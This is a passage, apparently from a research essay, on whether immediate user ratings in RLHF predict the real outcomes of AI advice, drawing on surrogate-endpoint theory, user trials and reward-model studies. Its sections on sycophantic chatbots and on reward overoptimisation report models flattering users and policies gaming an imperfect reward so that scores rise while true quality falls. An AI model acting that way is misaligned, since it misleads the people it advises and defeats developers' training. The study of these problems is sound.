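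### Early measurements in place of outcomes

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A trial that measures deaths can take many years, so they often use an earlier measurement, called a surrogate, such as tumour size. An immediate rating plays a similar role in RLHF, though developers seldom test whether it is a good substitute for the outcome of the advice.

Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate has to capture any relationship between the treatment and the outcome. In other words, once the surrogate $S$ is known, knowing the treatment $W$ should add nothing to a prediction of the outcome $Y$:

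$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

For advice, this means that among users who gave the same rating, those who got answer A should fare as well as those who got answer B. The ratings in Liang and colleagues' study of 200 people almost certainly fail this test, because customers of the two chatbots gave nearly equal first ratings but one group made much better purchases.

Several early measurements together may do better than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start with a dataset that contains both early measurements and final outcomes. From this they estimate the average outcome for people with early measurements $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

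$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

They then take an experiment that has only the early measurements, replace each person's missing outcome with this prediction, and compare the groups. The method gives the right average effect if the experiment assigned people to groups at random, the early measurements pass Prentice's test, and those measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, a requirement called comparability.

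Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect averaged 11.7 points over the first six quarters, so projecting it forward would have given nearly double the actual nine-year effect. Using data from three other places to predict long-term employment, the researchers estimated an effect of 6.1 points from the first six quarters, but only 1.1 points from the first quarter alone.

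This result is encouraging, but the early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare payments, which are largely the outcome itself measured sooner. A user's rating on the day of the conversation is much less closely related to how a job works out.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome worsens

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) used the term "surrogate paradox" for the most worrying failure, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

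*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a well-known example involving drugs for irregular heartbeats. People with more frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drugs reduced the irregular heartbeats. A trial in patients who had survived a heart attack then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

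Milder reversals have occurred on online platforms. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought such reversals were rare and suspected that published work exaggerates them. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But most of these matching decisions were not to launch, because most of the changes had no statistically significant effect. Agreement was lower for changes that seemed worth launching. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that the two-month results justified 79% of the launches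 a surrogate index recommended, and that the index identified 65% of the launches those results justified.

The experts also named the cases where reversals are more common, including changes to content quality. Advice seems closer to those cases than to a typical website change, because users may be unable to judge its quality at first.

### When an immediate rating could be valid

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele proposed for spotting a misleading surrogate. Could the treatment harm people in a way that bypasses the surrogate? Does something else explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome? Does the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

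Immediate ratings are poor substitutes for outcomes for three reasons. First, if a user resigns on an AI's advice, the resignation changes their life and the rating does not, so the rating can at most predict the outcome. Second, cheerful users may both rate advice highly and adapt well to new jobs, in which case ratings would predict outcomes even if the advice made no difference. Third, a more encouraging answer might raise ratings mainly among people who had already decided to leave their jobs, while ratings are informative mainly among those still undecided.

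If users who give higher ratings fare better, it does not follow that raising ratings helps them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains the same problem in cancer research, where a surrogate measure can predict how long patients live even when a treatment's effect on that measure does not predict its effect on survival.

Training makes the gap harder to close because it searches for answers that raise the surrogate. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases. If the advertiser then switches to clickbait, clicks rise without any increase in interest. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar problem. If activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty, a platform can raise seven-day activity by sending a notification every seven days, which breaks the link between the two.

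An immediate rating could be a valid surrogate if raters could recognise everything in an answer that would later matter, and could still do so after training had changed the answers. A rater with a reliable product table can come close to this when judging a claim about a television. For the job offer, it would help to have the company's accounts and the user's budget. Further early measurements would also help, such as whether the user checked those accounts before resigning and how the first month went. Athey and colleagues argue that using several measurements generally leaves less bias than using one, though a policy might learn to influence each of them.

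The developer would still have to check the rating against real outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, although even a few are valuable. For advice, this means comparing several pairs of policies to check whether the policy with better ratings also tends to produce better outcomes a year later. Ten such comparisons, each able to detect an effect of 0.05, would need about 125,600 people in total to reply to the follow-up. A large AI company has enough users to attempt this, but it would have to repeat some of the work as its models changed, because surrogates from old experiments can go out of date.

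## What happened to people who took AI advice

Trials so far have been much smaller and shorter than the year-long comparisons that could validate immediate ratings. Researchers gave some people advice from an AI model and others something else, then asked them how they felt, what they decided or how much they earned, a few minutes to a few months later.

Nearly all studies of people who took AI advice use a finished model, so unlike Liang and colleagues' study of 200 shoppers, they cannot show what training on immediate ratings does. They can show whether people who like a piece of advice later benefit from it, but only if the researchers measured both the liking and the benefit, and many measured just one.

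### Two to three weeks after the conversation

The trial closest to the job offer question comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about their situation and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed the problem they had chosen, and they differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete steps or included the participant's personal details. The ninth group, about 250 people, talked about a hobby instead. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

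About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later for a second session, partly because it paid a higher rate. Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot also made many suggestions. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice about careers (65%) than about health (73%), but they were not clearly more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed even the advice that an AI grader judged most consequential and hardest to reverse. The figures on following advice are self-reported, and some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

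Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The trial detected no lasting benefit or harm from personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies.

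If anything, people who got advice felt worse at first than those who chatted about hobbies, and no different later. This does not fit a simple account in which AI advice pleases people now and fails them later. The early difference may have little to do with the advice itself, since someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing a health worry will often feel worse than someone who has spent that time discussing gardening. Luettgau and colleagues also think the hobby chat temporarily made people feel better. Every group had a conversation, so the trial cannot separate these two explanations.

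A user's mood also differs from their rating of an answer, since a person can feel low after a difficult conversation and still think the advice was excellent. Participants rated the advice at the time on qualities such as how concrete, safe and valuable it was, and the researchers checked whether these ratings predicted who would follow it. Only participants' stated intention to follow the advice and how surprising they found it predicted this. Ratings of safety and value did not clearly improve the prediction once those two were included. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more during the conversation. However, the trial did not vary flattery, and people who invite flattery may also be more willing to act.

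The well-being of people who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than that of people who did not, and they were about one point more positive, on a five-point scale, when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. In the hobby group, people who followed the suggestions about their hobbies improved by at least as much (0.17 more than those who did not) and were just as positive about the suggestions. A company with data only from its own advice service would lack this comparison and would probably take the first result as proof that the advice worked. The confounding problem applies here too, because motivated people may both follow advice and feel better.

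An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. Around 6–8% did, with no detectable difference between groups. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but the trial had an unusual safeguard. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this screening, those replies would have reached 22 participants.

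*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a longer, four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. The assigned conditions also had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this comparison is confounded too, because they chose how much to use it.

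### Trials that found a benefit

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report better results for Flourish, a well-being app built around an AI chatbot. In autumn 2024 they randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Students assigned to the app used it on about three and a half days a week.

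By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations. If these scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with the app would report more positive feelings than one without it about 59% of the time. Loneliness fell faster in the app group, and belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing held steady in the app group but declined in the other group. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

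Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. Cachia and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis, but the statistical evidence is modest. Six of the twelve main outcomes passed the usual 5% threshold, far more than chance would normally produce, but none by much.

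The waiting list is a bigger limitation. Students knew whether they had the app, and those who had it may have felt better because someone was offering them support. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Luettgau and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing one chatbot conversation with another. With a waiting list, any lift from simply talking to a friendly chatbot would have looked like a benefit of the advice.

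Students also liked Flourish. When asked after week six what using it had been like, 58% said their well-being had improved, without being asked about it specifically. Their opinions therefore agreed with the outcomes, but they gave these opinions after experiencing the results for weeks. Companies collect most of their ratings much earlier.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a relationship that has ended. Seven days later, people who had used it were less distressed than a control group. After a month, among the 173 who responded, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. The difference of about 2.6 points was smaller than at seven days but still statistically significant. Because the control group improved about three-quarters as much as the chatbot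 group, a study without one would have greatly overstated the chatbot's effect.

Both trials are good evidence that AI conversations can help people for at least a few weeks. But they tested products built for one purpose, with particular exercises or techniques, so the results may not apply to an assistant that answers every kind of question.

### Flattery, trust and second thoughts

The results of two large experiments seem to conflict on what happens when a model tells people what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between people. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models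 affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a disapproving model over eight turns.

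After these live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its affirmation influenced them just as much.

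People preferred the answer that made them less likely to repair a relationship, which is close to the pattern that would make immediate ratings harmful. However, participants only stated what they were willing to do, and nobody recorded whether they later apologised or whether an apology helped. It is also unclear who had behaved badly in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations. Some of those people may have been right to refuse an apology, in which case the disapproving model gave them the worse advice.

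*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covers a much wider range of decisions and includes a group that received no AI advice. Its 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Most tasks carried real payments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately, talked for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or talked to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

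The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their first inclination. Without advice, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

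The added instruction raised the supporting share to 77%. With this extra flattery, the benefit almost disappeared, and people's choices were about as far apart as with no advice. But even this chatbot did not make choices more extreme than they were without advice.

Participants did not prefer the more flattering chatbot. They rated it slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant.

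| | Study of conflicts | Study of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Affirming AI with disapproving AI | No AI, ordinary AI and more flattering AI |
| Personal stake | A real or imagined quarrel | Mostly small sums of money |
| Measured afterwards | Sense of being right, willingness to make amends | The decision, and its accuracy where an answer existed |
| Which AI people preferred | The affirming one | The ordinary one, by a little |

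Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues show that people prefer affirmation to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann show that people who already receive a good deal of affirmation do not want more. Both can be true if people's liking for agreement levels off, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level users like best. They sent the opening message for each task to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but the slant had not grown since 2024. On this evidence, immediate ratings might keep models about as agreeable as they are now without necessarily making them more so.

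The two studies are harder to reconcile on whether agreement misleads people. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect a chatbot to be agreeable and discount its praise. An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a user gives their plan a 50% chance of being right, and the adviser endorses 90% of right plans and 60% of wrong ones. A user who knows this will raise the chance to 60% after an endorsement:

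$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.6$$

After an objection, the same reasoning lowers it to 20%. If the plan is in fact wrong, the user hears an endorsement 60% of the time and an objection 40% of the time, and ends up on average at

$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 44\%$$

The adviser flatters, but it still moves the user a little towards the truth. A second user, who believes the adviser endorses only 10% of wrong plans, becomes 90% confident after an endorsement and 10% confident after an objection. If the plan is wrong, this user's confidence averages 58%, so the same adviser has made this user more confident in a bad plan.

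Some of the evidence supports this account. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their first inclination than people who used them less, as we would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount affirmation. But Cheng and colleagues' participants did not discount it enough, and those who received affirmation still felt more in the right than those who met disapproval. A quarrel involves a person's view of themselves, and it may offer less of the factual information that helped people with a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage when a decision involves someone's identity. The user's job offer could resemble either case, since it involves pay and risk but may also involve pride.

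Both studies mainly measured what happened within a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer trial with some of the comparisons that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The trial assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Participants in the AI groups each had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. They rated their experience along the way and reported what they had done with the advice and how satisfying they found their social lives. The effect in the title builds up over many conversations, so a rating of one answer would be unlikely to capture it.

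### Profits, exams and symptoms

Business results are a firmer measure than moods or intentions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. In 2023, they gave a random half a WhatsApp assistant running on GPT-4, now a very old model. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received business guides, which few of them seem to have used. Owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over about two months.

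The researchers detected no average effect, but results differed between two groups they had planned in advance to compare. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version of the paper, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant. Those whose businesses had been doing better may have gained more than 15%, though the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss.

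The two groups asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, but their results seem to have differed because they acted on different ones. The weaker businesses were especially likely to cut prices and spend on advertising, which can lose money if the business isn't suited to it. The stronger ones picked more specific ideas, such as a way to get power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it would explain how similar suggestions could help one owner and harm another.

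The advice given to the weaker group could look reasonable. One milk seller in that group had passed on a supplier's price increase and was losing customers. The assistant suggested explaining the increase to customers and offering smaller quantities, discounts and a loyalty scheme. When the seller later asked what else to stock, it suggested other dairy products, starting small and asking customers what they wanted. The seller tried yoghurt, which failed, then asked again and got a list that began with making cheese.

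A rater would have good reason to prefer these replies to vaguer ones, because they are relevant, clear and practical, and even recommend market research. But a score for the text has to average over everyone who might act on it, and here the result depended on whether an owner could tell the good suggestions from the bad.

Otis and colleagues surveyed owners about the quality and relevance of all the business advice they had received in the past month, from any source, but did not collect a rating after each of the assistant's replies. In the online appendix, the assistant has no consistent effect on the survey answers, either overall or among the stronger or weaker businesses separately. The weaker businesses earned less, but their owners' opinions of the advice they received did not decline to match. This is only a hint that owners had not noticed the problem, because the questions were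 too broad to serve as ratings of the assistant.

An experiment in a Turkish high school found a clearer gap between how helpful AI seemed and how much students learned. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without AI. A second version of the chatbot, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, improved practice performance by 127% and left exam results about the same as for students without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

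Here the practice score is a surrogate that improved while the outcome got worse. In the second version, instructions about how to help largely removed the harm without any change to the underlying model's training. Those instructions could raise or lower a user's immediate rating, since a student who wants an answer tonight may be annoyed to receive a hint.

Health trials often measure how AI advice is judged but not what happens to the people who take it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App, that compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an assistant built to prepare people for a medical appointment. Right after the conversation, people who had used either version of the assistant were more likely than those who had used the basic chatbot to feel prepared,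 confident about what to ask and willing to use the tool again. Clinicians who read the conversations judged the assistant's more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. These judgments all concern the preparation, so they do not show whether the appointments went better.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports longer-term effects. Researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot around a clinic visit and tracked patients' use of care three to six months after the intervention ended. Those who used the chatbot did not visit more or less often than the others, but an effect on their diagnostic tests persisted. Either a single conversation changed what patients asked for, or they later consulted other AI tools on their own. Tests and visits are real consequences of advice, but whether more or fewer of them helps a patient depends on the findings and the cost.

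In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical cases with known answers. Participants had to name a likely condition and decide how urgently to seek care. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used whatever source they normally would. When given the cases directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

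Much of the models' medical knowledge was lost in the conversation. Users left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right condition when a model listed it among others, much as the Kenyan owners did not always pick the right suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions and offer fewer distractions. But testing the models' medical knowledge would not have revealed this problem, and when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulations did not predict how real people would fail.

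## Whether reward models predict downstream outcomes

Like the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested, a reward model can do well on tests that don't involve users and still be a poor guide to what helps them. Developers who call a reward model good may mean that it agrees with ratings not used to train it, that it produces a policy that does better on standard tests, or that people who receive high-scoring answers end up better off. Researchers have measured the first two many times but have published very little on the third.

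### Agreement with labels the reward model has not seen

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers from outside its training data, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested as a judge, including leading models of 2025, agreed with people 60% to 70% of the time on PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human choices. There may not be much room to improve, because people also disagree with each other, as OpenAI's contractors did.

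Reward scores seem to agree better with human ratings when researchers compare whole models instead of single answers. *CHARM* (2025) reports that language models with higher ratings from Chatbot Arena voters also tended to get higher average reward scores, although reward models consistently overrated some of them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models against correct answers instead of people's tastes. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real requests that earlier benchmarks had not used. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A sixth group has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow",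 and a good reward model should score all of these above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any. The best reward model averaged 84.1% across the six groups but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

Such a benchmark can show whether a reward model misses an invented fact. The question about the job offer has no known correct answer, so the benchmark can't resolve it.

### Picking the best of several answers

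Developers can use a reward model without further training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the policy generates $N$ answers to a prompt, and the developer returns the one the reward model scores highest.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models predicted the quality of the answers they selected. For each prompt in seven standard tests, a small open model wrote 16 answers, each reward model selected one, and the researchers graded it. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on the seven tests, so they accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in those results between reward models. This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but six of the seven tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, where a program can check the answer.

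The link seems weaker when a good answer depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge answers for particular people. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling, and 0.37 with their ranking after training with PPO. Two alternative benchmarks did worse. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, it scored about 0.92 for both uses, but the alternatives also scored 0.66–0.70.

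### One wrong answer at the top

Average accuracy can also hide the mistake that matters most. Suppose a policy writes ten answers to the job question, and we know their true utility. The worst is a confident assurance that the new company cannot fail. The reward model puts this answer first and ranks the other nine in the correct order.

Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can select very different answers. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst of ten answers first and orders the other nine correctly. Of the 45 possible pairs, it gets the nine that include the worst answer wrong and the other 36 right, so its accuracy is $36/45 = 80\%$, but best-of-ten sampling returns the worst answer. A reward model that ranked the best answer last and ordered the other nine correctly would also score 80%, but best-of-ten would return the second-best answer.

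Now suppose the developer draws only $n$ of the ten answers at random and returns the one that the first reward model scores highest. The draw includes the worst answer with probability $n/10$. If it doesn't, the answer returned has an average true rank of $10/(n+1)$, where 1 is the best. The overall average is therefore

$$\frac{n}{10} \times 10 + \left(1 - \frac{n}{10}\right) \times \frac{10}{n+1} = n + \frac{10-n}{n+1}$$

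| Answers drawn, $n$ | Chance of returning the worst | Average true rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 30% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers is slightly better than taking one at random. Adding more answers mainly raises the chance that the persuasive one is chosen. Reinforcement learning would have a similar effect. If the scores are one point apart and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, a policy that starts by giving all ten answers equally often would end up giving the persuasive answer, which is the worst, more than 99.9% of the time.

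The 80% in this example is accuracy against true utility, which benchmarks of human preference don't measure. If the raters also mistakenly preferred the confident answer, their choices would match the reward model's in all 45 pairs, and its accuracy on such a benchmark would be 100%.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in trained reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold scores. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

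It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score then followed these formulas for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score improves at the start, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly errors in the smaller reward model reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak.

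The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen for illustration. The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

| Answers to choose from, $N$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not raise the gold score for the same amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

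Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied the same problem in methods like DPO, which need no separate reward model. They also found a rise followed by a fall, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

The curve is now a standard picture of what goes wrong when a policy optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model. It is limited evidence about the quality of advice, because the gold score, like the reward model's score, is a judgment of the text. Optimising against a reward model that copied the gold scores perfectly would never lower the gold score in this experiment, however badly the highest-scoring advice worked out for the people who took it.

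### Training a policy

Reward model benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues trained the same small policy with PPO using 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO if they suited the policy.

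Some high-scoring reward models worked poorly for training a policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if both descended from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

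*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy is not enough. Reinforcement learning depends on how much the scores differ between answers that the policy is likely to write, but accuracy measures only which answer scores higher.

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and two reward models both score the better one higher, one by 1 point and the other by 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, and best-of-two sampling would return the same answer with either. The variance of two equally likely scores is a quarter of the squared gap, so it is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0025 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

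$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a hundredth as large, this minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. Multiplying all the scores by ten would offset the lower variance in this simple case, so the researchers put every reward model on a common scale in their experiments. On that scale, a reward model with low variance gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if its scores for other answers differ widely.

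One experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on different reward models, treating a separate reward model's scores as the true rewards. One of the models ranked every pair of answers correctly because it was made by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but their scores had about three to six times the variance of the perfectly accurate model's. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

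After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues do not suggest that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. With longer training, inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

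### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues found two reward models with almost the same accuracy, but one improved a policy and the other made it worse. Both were generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether those reasons matched a reference explanation. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and how often its reasons failed this check when its choice was correct.

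| Benchmark | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, wrong reasons | Qwen3-14B, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy also kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but with RRM-32B its average score on those tests collapsed.

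In one example, two replies address someone who froze during a presentation. One is kind and has a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the kind reply because of its list gets the pair right, but training on its choices could lead a model to write more lists without becoming kinder.

Across the reward models compared, accuracy on the three benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.22–0.38 with the trained policy's results, while the share of choices that were right for the right reasons had a correlation of 0.92–0.96. Policies also scored higher when the reward model was trained to give good reasons. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the policy averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the reward model learned only from whether its choices were right.

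These correlations come from a handful of closely related reward models, so they may be lower for others. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, and for two of the benchmarks it did so after being given the correct answer. The researchers checked Gemini's verdicts against human annotators, but they acknowledge that a choice can have several good reasons. This is likely with advice, where one person may prefer answer B because it includes a question about savings, and another because it doesn't present guesses about the future as fact.

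### Predicting how users react

All these tests leave out the person who receives the answer. In the closest published study of real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would add a heart emoji to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share to one in ten in their training set of a million examples.

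The reward model then scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave each version hearts in live tests. A reward model can therefore predict very well how a new chatbot will change a user behaviour that developers can measure immediately and in large numbers.

Hearts are still a reaction to the text, but Han and colleagues found that users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to come back. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. If 30% of a group would otherwise return, that means about 31.6%. This may only be because happier users both give more hearts and return more often. The researchers also report that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much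 harder to model.

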